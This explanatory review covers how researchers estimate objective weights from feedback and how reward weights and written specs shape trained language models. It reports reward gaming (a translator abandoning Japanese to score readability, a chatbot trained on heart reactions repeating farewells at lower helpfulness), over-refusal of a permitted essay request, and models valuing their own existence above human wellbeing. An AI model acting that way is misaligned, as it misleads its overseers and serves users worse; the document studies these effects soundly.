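In those tests the agent received the weights. To see whether it could discover them, Yang and colleagues froze the policy and gave the agent a new task that returned only a total score, computed with hidden weights. The agent tried weights drawn from a bell curve around its current guess and moved the guess toward those that scored well.

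The easier task was a branching tree with 64 fruits, each containing different amounts of six nutrients. In each of six versions, only one nutrient counted. After 15 episodes, the agent had put between 0.75 and 0.96 of the weight on the right one. The harder task was the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, with five objectives and 100 episodes:

| The only objective that counted | Weight the agent gave it | Objective with the largest weight |
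|---|---|---|
| Moving forward | 0.53 | Moving forward |
| Saving time | 0.22 | Staying alive (0.25) |
| Staying alive | 0.35 | Staying alive |
| Collecting coins | 0.70 | Collecting coins |
| Eliminating enemies | 0.23 | Collecting coins (0.39) |

Yang and colleagues describe this as good alignment with the hidden weights, but the agent identified the right objective in only three of the five versions. Equal weights would have given each objective 0.2, so in two versions the agent learned very little about the right one. The hidden weights were never a mixture of objectives in these versions.

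An agent can't always learn the exact weight from scores, however long it plays. In the town example, any speed weight above 4/7 leads to road A, so a program that receives only the finished road's score can't distinguish 0.6 from 0.95. The difference doesn't matter until the options change. If engineers propose a fourth road worth (7.5, 5), a town with a weight of 0.6 should build it, since it scores 6.5 and road A scores 6.2, but a program that had estimated the weight at 0.95 would still choose A.

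### A household robot and its users

People rarely give exact scores, so *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) compares three other kinds of feedback, all from real users. A simulated robot searches a house for an object with five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. The researchers trained one weight-conditioned policy for 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses and then froze it. Human experts wrote the right weights for five scenarios, such as a user who is late for a meeting or one whose child is asleep at midnight.

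In the demonstration method, a person steers the robot, and the program searches for the weights that would make the policy most likely to choose the same moves. In the comparison method, a person watches two of the robot's paths and picks the one that suits the scenario better. The program uses the standard formula for pairwise choices, with each path's weighted reward as its score, to find the weights that make the person's answers most likely. People can also compare two groups of paths, each generated from a different region of possible weights, and each answer rules out the region whose paths were not chosen. In the language method, ChatGPT generates five weights from a description of the scenario.

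Hwang and colleagues scored each method by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and 0 when they have no objective in common. One demonstration scored 0.71, and ChatGPT scored between 0.48 and 0.61, depending on the prompt. The best result, 0.94, came from 25 comparisons between groups of two paths.

These numbers look less impressive when compared with a program that ignores the user and weights all five objectives equally. The paper's supplement prints six sets of expert weights as examples for ChatGPT, and equal weights have a similarity of 0.66 to 0.78 with them. If the weights for the five scenarios are similar to these six sets, a single demonstration did no better than equal weights, and ChatGPT did worse.

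Hwang and colleagues also asked people which of two paths suited a scenario. One path used the weights estimated for that scenario, and the other used weights estimated for a different one. People chose the intended path 65 percent of the time with groups of two, 60 percent with ChatGPT and 56 percent with a demonstration, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. ChatGPT did better than the demonstration even though its weights were less similar to the experts' weights, so similarity to expert weights is an imperfect guide to what users notice.

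The fixed-weight baseline consisted of five separately trained policies, each weighting one objective four times as heavily as the others. When exploring the house was the priority, the fixed policy found the object in 20 percent of episodes and the weight-conditioned policy in 68 percent, although the fixed policy explored much more. This shows that one flexible policy can replace several fixed ones. Nobody compared paths based on estimated weights with paths based on a sensible default, so the results don't show whether users were better off with estimated weights.

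### When the objectives also have to be learned

Engineers had already written a reward for each of the robot's five objectives, whereas Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn the rewards from feedback. The feedback came from a *scripted teacher*, a program that uses the true rewards to pick the better of two short stretches of behavior under given weights. If the teacher compares the same stretches by speed alone, by quiet alone and by mixtures of the two, the learner can infer separate rewards for speed and quiet. In each round, the teacher compared 300 pairs under each of 10 sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers.

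Mu and colleagues did not include a fixed-weight baseline. They compared their agent, which learned its reward from a scripted teacher's preferences, with one trained on the true rewards. Averaged over many weights, their agent did about as well on three standard test problems and better at managing a simulated energy store and driving on a simulated highway. They attribute this to the flexibility of preferences. But the teacher computed its answers from the true rewards, so the answers couldn't contain any information that the other agent lacked. The learned reward may have just been easier to optimize.

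This method doesn't recover anyone's weights. Mu and colleagues suggest that the operator of an energy store could raise the weight on cost when electricity is expensive, but the operator would have to decide by how much. They also prove that if the teacher compares policies on one objective at a time, the answers are enough to identify every policy on the Pareto front, including those in its dents, such as road B at (5, 5). The agent they trained uses weighted sums and doesn't have this advantage.

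*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) handles teachers who disagree. In one task, a simulated runner has two scripted teachers. One gives speed a weight of 0.6 and saving energy a weight of 0.4, and the other reverses these weights. LEMUR learns a separate reward from each teacher's answers, normally 3,900 per teacher in this task. It then trains six policies that weigh the two teachers differently, and each teacher chooses among them. LEMUR never learns the weights between the teachers from feedback, so it is a form of decision support.

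For a fixed-weight baseline, Adikari and colleagues trained a single agent on the average of the two learned rewards. It hardly improved in any of four environments, while LEMUR performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the teachers' true preferences. They attribute the baseline's poor results to averaging conflicting feedback. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two teachers' weights average (0.5, 0.5), which is close to each teacher's own weights. LEMUR had other advantages. Each teacher's result came from the best of six policies for that teacher, while the baseline had one policy for both. The six policies also shared their experience, and LEMUR did much worse without this sharing.

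MORAL, an older method in the same comparison, does learn the weights between teachers. It infers each teacher's reward from demonstrations, freezes it, and then uses answers to up to 5,000 questions to set the weights. Refining the weights is of little use if the frozen rewards are wrong. In a simulated hopping task, MORAL's results rose and then steadily fell, which Adikari and colleagues attribute to the frozen rewards.

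In a small test with real people, members of the LEMUR team acted as the two teachers. Each answered 200 questions in under half an hour, following a written instruction to prefer either fast or calm movement. The fast teacher's answers led to long, bounding strides, and the calm teacher's answers led to a low, crouched gait.

### Planted weights and real preferences

All these studies except Mu and colleagues' and parts of LEMUR measure how well a program recovers weights chosen in advance, and even in those two the teachers follow preset preferences. Researchers need to know the right weights to check the program's estimates. Some also assign goals to human participants. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), 21 people recruited online chose magazine covers to match an assigned goal, such as high realism, instead of their own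 taste.

People change their minds outside an experiment, but Hwang et al. and Mu et al. explicitly assume that preferences stay constant. If preferences change, a program that gives all past answers equal weight could do badly. For example, if a resident answers 100 questions with a speed weight of 0.8 and then 100 similar questions with a weight of 0.2, the pooled estimate will be around 0.5, and the program will build road B, which the resident never wanted. The program itself may have caused the change in the resident's preferences.

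Several robots cope with changing weights. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, the experimenters switched a humanoid's weights twice per trial, and it performed about as well on each objective as a baseline with a single mode of motion. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the network that adjusts the four-legged robot's weights acts less often than the walking policy, to prevent erratic switching. Training also penalizes abrupt changes, more heavily when the robot is steady than when it is turning or speeding up.

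The robot does not have to notice in either case that a person wants something different. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) comes closer. Its robot accepts corrections in ordinary language while it moves, interprets them using what its cameras show, and turns them first into rules and then into new weights. Change is much easier to detect this way because the user announces it. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), a paper on AI managers for teams of humans and AI agents, claims that multi-objective methods break when weights shift during use. These robots show that the claim is too broad, but the paper also notes that inferring new weights from a few corrections remains unexplored in teams of agents working on tasks with checkable results.

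A method that tolerates some wrong answers can still be misled by a user who lies consistently. Adikari and colleagues reversed up to 15 percent of the scripted teachers' answers at random, and LEMUR still performed reasonably well. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes answers without error but describes older methods that tolerate a limited number of inconsistent ones. However, if a resident with a true speed weight of 0.6 answers every question as if it were 0.9, the program will recover 0.9 and fit the answers very well.

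Missing objectives could mislead a program in the same way. In the tests by Yang and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues, the right weights covered exactly the objectives the program could weigh. But suppose the user of a household robot dislikes it entering bedrooms, and privacy isn't one of the five objectives. The user would prefer paths with less exploring, so the program would lower the weight on exploration, and the robot would search the kitchen less thoroughly too. A program that learns the rewards from comparisons, as LEMUR does, could in principle learn about the objection, but only if the clips show enough for the user to notice the robot entering bedrooms.

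### Choosing the questions

The kind of question a program asks can matter as much as the number of questions. If a resident prefers road A to road B, the program learns only that w, the weight on speed, is above 4/7. It could instead ask how much faster B would have to be for the two roads to be equally good. If the answer is a third of a point, then 9w + 2(1 − w) = (6 + 1/3)w + 6(1 − w), so w is exactly 0.6. *QUIVER* (2026), a method that chooses between the two kinds of question, assumes that adjustment questions like the second are more informative but more tiring.

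*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses simple, carefully chosen comparisons. Its program finds a benchmark policy that the user likes, then estimates the value of several other policies relative to it. For example, if road C is worth 77.4 percent as much as road A to a resident, then 0.774(2 + 7w) = 9 − 7w, which again gives a w of about 0.6. The program could find the percentage by asking the resident to choose between C and a chance of getting A, and raising or lowering the chance after each answer. Ten such answers would narrow the percentage to about a tenth of a percentage point.

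Comparing single outcomes would mislead when results vary, so Shao and colleagues describe each policy by a few typical outcomes and their probabilities. For example, a traveler might choose between a subway that always takes an hour and a road that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten but three hours otherwise.

The number of comparisons needed to recover a user's weights provably grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that any method that never fails needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons in the worst case, where d is the number of weights and ε is the permitted error. Each answer has at most three possible values (better, worse or equal), so Q answers can distinguish at most 3^Q sets of weights. Halving the error therefore adds a roughly constant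 number of questions per objective, provided that the answers are truthful and the weights do not change.

### How much feedback buys how much accuracy

The household robot gives the best measurements with human answers:

| Type of comparison | Answers | Paths watched | Similarity to expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single paths | 50 | 100 | 0.36 |
| Single paths | 200 | 400 | 0.59 |
| Single paths | 500 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
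| Groups of two | 5 | 20 | 0.69 |
| Groups of two | 10 | 40 | 0.79 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.94 |
| Groups of five | 2 | 20 | 0.72 |
| Groups of five | 4 | 40 | 0.68 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.86 |

With the same 100 paths, groups of two gave far more accurate estimates than single paths. The single-path estimates had a concentration index of 0.8 at every sample size, the highest value possible for an ordinary Gini index with five objectives, so the program was apparently putting all the weight on one objective, and often the wrong one. Picking an objective at random would give an average similarity of about 0.32 to expert weights of 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others. The estimates from 50 answers were only slightly better, at 0.36.

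Learning the rewards as well as the weights takes more feedback. Adikari and colleagues varied the number of answers each scripted teacher gave from 260 to 5,200. The policies were adequate with 260 answers, and more answers gave better results and faster learning. Asking about the pairs the program was least sure of helped modestly, and showing the teacher 50-step clips instead of single steps helped more.

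For a system with five known objectives, about 25 well-designed group comparisons per user therefore seem a realistic number to plan for. With only five comparisons, using equal weights might work just as well as learning them.

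## Experiments on whether stated priorities reach the trained model

Designers can take the weights from a committee or estimate them from users' answers, but a training algorithm still has to turn them into behavior. The household robot's policy takes its weights as an input, whereas most language models don't. Developers usually train these models on a weighted sum of rewards, or describe the priorities in a document and train the model to follow it. In both cases, the trained model may make a different trade-off from the one its designers specified.

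### From weights to a learning signal

Many developers train language models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often between 4 and 16, and a program scores each one. GRPO calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

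Developers who use several rewards usually add them up and apply GRPO to the totals. Suppose an assistant earns one reward for quality and another for safety, with equal weights. In a large group of answers, the quality scores have a standard deviation of 1, the safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. The variance of the total is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01, so its standard deviation is about 1.005. GRPO divides by this standard deviation when it computes each answer's advantage. Being one standard deviation above average on quality therefore adds 1/1.005, or about 0.995, to the advantage, while being one standard deviation above average on safety adds only 0.1/1.005, or about 0.0995. Quality has ten times the effect of safety on the learning signal, even though the weights are equal.

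Rewards that pull against each other can do worse than that. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that with many answers per group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ).

Here σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation, σ is the total's standard deviation, and Xᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. If quality and safety had a correlation of −0.5, their covariance would be −0.05, and the formula would give about −0.42 for safety. Safer answers would then tend to get lower advantages, even though safety has the same positive weight as quality.

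Designers could multiply the safety reward by 10, but the right multiplier changes as the model learns. When the model's pass rate rises from 50 to 99 percent, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, so the reward has less influence on training at the same stated weight.

### Three ways to rescale the rewards

MO-GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately, then adds the results. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) does the same but multiplies each rescaled reward by its weight before adding, then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) adds the rewards first, as GRPO does, and changes only the divisor, replacing the total's standard deviation with the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards. That sum includes each reward's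 correlation of 1 with itself, so the divisor for two uncorrelated rewards is √2.

The table shows what each method does with an answer that is one standard deviation above average on both quality and safety, if every group in the batch is alike:

| Method | Advantage from quality | Advantage from safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.995 | 0.0995 | 10 to 1 |
| MO-GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| GDPO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 to 1 |
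| CorrGRPO | 0.71 | 0.07 | 10 to 1 |

The three papers disagree about what GRPO gets wrong. Ichihara and colleagues think it balances rewards poorly, because the most variable reward has the most influence. Liu and colleagues are more concerned that it loses information. Suppose the model writes two answers and can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for formatting. If one answer scores 0 and the other 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better answer scores 2, so meeting both requirements earns no more credit than meeting one. Under GDPO, raising the better answer's score from 1 to 2 doubles the advantages to −1.41 and 1.41, before the final rescaling.

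Hu and colleagues think GRPO's division is useful in principle, because it makes the training step smaller when the rewards largely repeat each other. Their only objection is that a reward on a large scale can control the size of the step. In their example, four answers are each scored on three rewards. The first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and the third is nearly unrelated to them but varies much more. All the variances and covariances add up to 15.55, and GRPO divides by the square root of that total. The third reward's variance is 14.17, or 91 percent of the total.

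For those four answers, CorrGRPO divides by about 2.32 where GRPO divides by 3.94, so all four advantages become 1.7 times as large and keep the same proportions. The third reward therefore remains just as dominant in choosing between them. Hu and colleagues prove that, within any group, their method changes the size of the training step but not its direction. It can still change the overall result, because it makes some prompts count for more than others.

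The ten-to-one ratio is a distortion only if the designers meant equal weights to give safety and quality equal influence on which answers the model learns from. That requires MO-GRPO or GDPO. If they meant that a point of safety is worth a point of quality, GRPO and CorrGRPO preserve that. As published, MO-GRPO also cancels any weights designers put on the rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation removes every constant factor. A designer who gave safety ten times the weight of style would get the same training as one who weighted them equally. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment is a problem in such cases and leave a weighted version to future work.

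Rescaling within each group can also magnify noise. Swing weighting gives a criterion little weight when the options hardly differ on it, but MO-GRPO and GDPO rescale the scores so that every reward has the same spread. If 15 of 16 answers pass a safety check, the one that fails gets a rescaled safety score of about −3.9, which may be just what a designer wants. But if the 16 safety scores differ by only a hundredth of a point, mostly because the reward model is imprecise, the methods magnify those differences too.

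In *BalCapRLa*, an Apple paper on image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO can't distinguish answers with the same total reward, no matter how much the individual rewards differ, and treat this as a defect. But designers who add up rewards have declared such answers equally good. GDPO can't always distinguish them either. If three answers score 1, 1 and 0 for correctness and 0, 0 and 1 for formatting, every total is 1. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give these answers nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the two sets of rescaled scores are exact opposites and cancel.

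### Results in translation, tool use and programming

Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One answer written in English scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 36 percent of the time, and the MO-GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 69 percent of the time.

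The same model also learned to translate into Chinese. Before training, 15 percent of its outputs weren't in Chinese. GRPO raised this to 69 percent, while MO-GRPO, which balances the rewards, lowered it to 6 percent. Adding a large penalty for writing in the wrong language cut GRPO's figure to 1.2 percent. GPT-4o-mini then preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.5 percent of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74 percent. Most of the damage therefore came from a readability score that rewarded text in the wrong language, and correcting that flaw helped nearly as much as balancing the rewards.

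When two rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can leave the model almost unchanged. In a test on general instructions, one reward model favored long answers and a second reward favored answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO, which equalizes the rewards' influence, ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting scores. Ichihara and colleagues call this the best outcome, but that is true only for someone unwilling to give up some of one reward for more of the other.

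Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools. With GDPO, 81 percent of its outputs were correctly formatted and its average accuracy was 33 percent, compared with 76 and 30 percent with GRPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model never learned the format, although its accuracy was close to that of standard GRPO.

CorrGRPO had the largest reported gains. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 34 of 228 programming problems before training, 36 after GRPO, 37 after GDPO and 55 after CorrGRPO. On a test of agents that have to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, a 3-billion-parameter model's combined score for usefulness and security was 60 percent with GRPO and 90 percent with CorrGRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with CorrGRPO than with GRPO. Since CorrGRPO keeps the balance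 between rewards within each group, its gains can't come from correcting that balance. Hu and colleagues suggest that it keeps the model's answers varied for longer, which gives the model more chance to find good ones. Combining CorrGRPO with GDPO lowered average accuracy on four programming tests from 48.9 to 48.2 percent.

### Turning a weight down

A more direct test is to change a stated weight and see whether the model's behavior changes with it. Liu and colleagues used two training methods, GDPO and GRPO, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On AIME, a hard competition, 86 percent of the original model's answers exceeded that limit and 55.4 percent were correct. After training with equal weights, almost no answers exceeded the limit, but accuracy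 fell to 53.1 percent with GDPO and 50.2 percent with GRPO.

Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on the length reward to 0.75 and 0.5, which changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. They conclude that a model maximizes the easier reward almost regardless of its weight.

Another possible explanation is that the model followed the weights correctly, but the designers misjudged what those weights implied. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 20 percent of the time with a short answer and 50 percent of the time with a long one. If the length weight is w, a short answer earns an average reward of 0.2 + w and a long one earns 0.5. The short answer is better whenever w is above 0.3, so it is the better choice at weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the long answer is better at 0.25.

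Changing the reward formula worked better than changing the length weight. When Liu and colleagues gave the length point only to correct answers, GDPO reached 57.7 percent accuracy on AIME, with 12.3 percent of answers too long. A short wrong answer had scored as much as a long right one under the original rule with equal weights, but it scores nothing under the new rule. With the new rule in place, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the number of long answers. For example, if a short answer is right 40 percent of the time and a long one 60 percent, the short answer averages 0.4(1 + w), where w is the length weight, and the long one averages 0.6. The short answer therefore scores higher only when w is above 0.5, whereas under the old rule it would score higher whenever w is above 0.2.

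The fixed-weight runs in Lu and colleagues' paper also show that a stated priority can have little effect. In one set of GRPO runs, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with half the weight on accuracy, and again with a quarter on accuracy and the rest divided between brevity and clarity. The best checkpoints averaged 83.6 and 83.5 percent accuracy, respectively, and the second version's answers were slightly longer, at 842 tokens compared with 831.

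### Weights that follow training progress

Lu and colleagues propose two ways to adjust training during a run. Their first method keeps the designers' relative weights fixed and multiplies the whole reward by a factor that depends on the latest checkpoint. The factor is 0.5 if the checkpoint does not improve the Pareto front found so far, and it approaches 2 as the improvement grows. The results were mixed. With equal weights and GRPO, for example, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 82.5 percent while clarity rose from 93.5 to 95.5 percent.

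The second method does change the relative weights. At each step, it computes each objective's *gradient*, the direction in which that objective would push the model's parameters. It raises an objective's weight if its gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the others. With GRPO, the resulting model matched the best fixed-weight accuracy of 83.6 percent, and its answers were clearer and used 650 tokens, compared with at least 831 for the fixed-weight models. With another algorithm, RLOO, its answers were shorter and clearer than those of the fixed-weight models, but it was a percentage point less accurate than the best of them. The method needed about six fewer training steps on average to reach its best results, out of roughly 70.

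The weight on brevity dropped from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy, though nobody had said that accuracy mattered more. The model learned to be brief quickly while its accuracy kept improving, so the algorithm moved weight to accuracy, where there was more left to learn. Because the algorithm sets the weights by the model's progress and ignores anyone's preferences, a company that wanted very short answers for a voice assistant would have seen the same shift.

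The update rule could also reduce the weight of an objective that conflicts with the rest. Suppose helpfulness and clarity push the model in one direction and safety pushes it in the opposite direction, all with equal force. The rule multiplies the first two weights by e^s and the safety weight by e^(−s), where s depends on the learning rate and number of steps, and then rescales all three to add up to 1. When s reaches 1, safety's weight has fallen from 33 percent to about 6 percent. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between weights stays bounded under suitable learning rates, but the bound can be large.

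Dynamic weighting helped only slightly when objectives conflicted, as in two other 8-billion-parameter models, Ministral and Llama 3.1, where shortening the answers consistently reduced accuracy. It can save effort by shifting training away from objectives the model already does well on, but someone still has to decide which objective matters more when improving one makes another worse.

Designers can build a value judgment into the rule that adjusts reward weights. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical chatbot from Alibaba. Its training first puts all rewards on a common scale, using statistics fixed in advance. It then raises or lowers each weight according to how difficult the task is, how risky the answer looks and how much the reward repeats the others. The designers decided to give priority to risk when they wrote this rule.

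### Priorities written in words

Companies also state priorities in documents that guide training. In its Model Spec, for instance, OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid giving dangerous help, without specifying numerically how much of one to give up for the other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests where such principles conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, an employee asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut costs by half.

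Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favored each value. In over 70,000 cases the answers diverged substantially across most of the models. Some of this divergence reflects different companies' priorities, but five of the models came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow the same document.

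Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with the Model Spec. The majority of judges found fault with all five answers for 1.1 percent of random requests and 5.1 percent of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If five very different answers all fail, the Model Spec may well allow no acceptable answer. This seemed to be the case for some requests for risky information, because answering broke the safety rules and refusing broke the rule about assuming good intentions.

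In other cases the document was too vague to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. The judges passed all of these answers, whether or not they offered other ways to stay safe. Each pair of judges reached the same verdict only 68 to 77 percent of the time. When a homeschool science plan left out evolution and climate change, one judge approved it because it contained nothing false, while another faulted the omission.

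When all the models fail on the same request, the cause is not always a flaw in the specification. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between factual accuracy and the rule that models should present any point of view. But the Model Spec contained a similar example, in which a model should write a tobacco company's business plan without moral objections. The refusals look at least as much like a failure of training to instill a stated priority as like a flaw in the specification.

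In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five broad values and removed much of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Having fewer detailed rules reduces the chance of contradictions, but it also means that more trade-offs are settled in training, so outsiders have to infer from the model's behavior how it weighs those values.

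Giving a finished model a list of priorities is not a reliable substitute for training. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy. They ranked the values by each model's answers, and again by its choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. Next, they put each model's abstract ranking into its instructions and repeated the dilemmas. The two rankings matched modestly better for a few models and worse for many, including all the Claude models. An ordered list of 16 values may be too long to apply, since the paper cites earlier work in which such instructions helped much more with three values than with six.

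### Trade-offs that nobody specified

A model can also have trade-offs that appear in no reward formula or document. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure them by giving 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asking which they preferred. The models had to answer A or B. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions with the options swapped and fitted a utility to each of 500 outcomes. Each utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

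Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. They also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models had them in less than 1 percent of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems, and they report cases where a model valued its own existence above human well-being. The fitted utilities imply hidden value choices, such as how many lives in one region the model treats as equal to one life in another. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, which reduced its political bias.

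Forcing models to choose may create some of this coherence. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract comparisons, the models did so between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Rankings that excluded those answers predicted forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. A model may have a few firm priorities and no settled view on most other comparisons, even though a forced-choice test produces a number for every comparison.

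Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that the exchange rates between outcomes also depend on the task. They gave five models more than 1.2 million paired choices, either as bare questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treats one life in one region as worth two in another, a shift of that size could raise the ratio to nearly five to one or reverse it to 0.8 to one.

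Some of this variation could reflect the audience. A model writing a video script has to write in the voice of the person on camera, so its choice may reflect what it predicts such a person would say. Readers and viewers still receive that choice, so a trade-off measured with a bare question may not describe what they get when the model is doing a task.

Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare 15 countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. Every model favored richer, mostly Western countries more than its own average across the five settings when it got the bare question, and less than that average when it was writing a video script. Earlier audits that used only bare questions had therefore measured the models near one end of their range.

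## Training chatbots on their users' reactions

Companies can also reward a chatbot for how its users react to it, much as social media platforms rank posts by likes and comments. Users might press a thumbs-up button, add a heart or come back the next day. Companies get these reactions for free, whereas they have to pay raters to compare answers. Meta and OpenAI have both reported the results of adding such reactions to the training of chatbots with millions of users.

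### A trial with heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart. They do this for about 0.1 percent of messages, often to end a conversation on a warm note. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned the hearts into a reward.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. It scored a message that got a heart above one that didn't about 85 percent of the time. Its average predictions for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in heart reactions. But it was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so they expected it to improve only tone and style.

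The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, which were scored by reward models based on expert annotators' judgments. Only the weight on hearts differed. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
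|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 in the moderate version and 1,280 in the aggressive one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the smaller gain is 0.7 to 18.7 percent. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, though one user may give many hearts. The larger gain is much more certain, with an interval of 19 to 37 percent.

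Helpfulness fell by about 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the reward model's predictions unchanged but shrink the 16 percent loss to about 2 percent. The difference between scores is more informative. By the standard formula for pairwise choices, a gap of 0.25 means an annotator would prefer the more helpful answer about 56 percent of the time.

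Adding a weight of 0.3 on hearts raised the total weight to 1.3, which reduced helpfulness's share from 70 percent to 54 percent even though its stated weight never changed. Han and colleagues likewise explain the trade-off by a limited training budget, in which more effort on hearts leaves less for helpfulness and safety.

Meta chose hearts partly because users who give more of them are more likely to return. If a new user's heart rate on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. But the aggressive version raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points. If the association were causal and held for such small changes, the odds of staying would rise by about 0.02 percent. The trial therefore shows that Meta can get more hearts by training for them, but gives little reason to expect that more users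 will stay.

### Farewells and refusals

Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation with the aggressive version, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot kept wishing them well and saying goodbye. Han and colleagues saw this kind of repetition only in the aggressive version, but "bye" had already become nearly three times as common in the moderate one.

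But farewells can't explain most of the 28 percent gain in hearts. The share of messages containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points, and if each of those messages was twice as likely to get a heart, the total would rise by only about 2 percent. Most of the gain probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone, which many users may have liked. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

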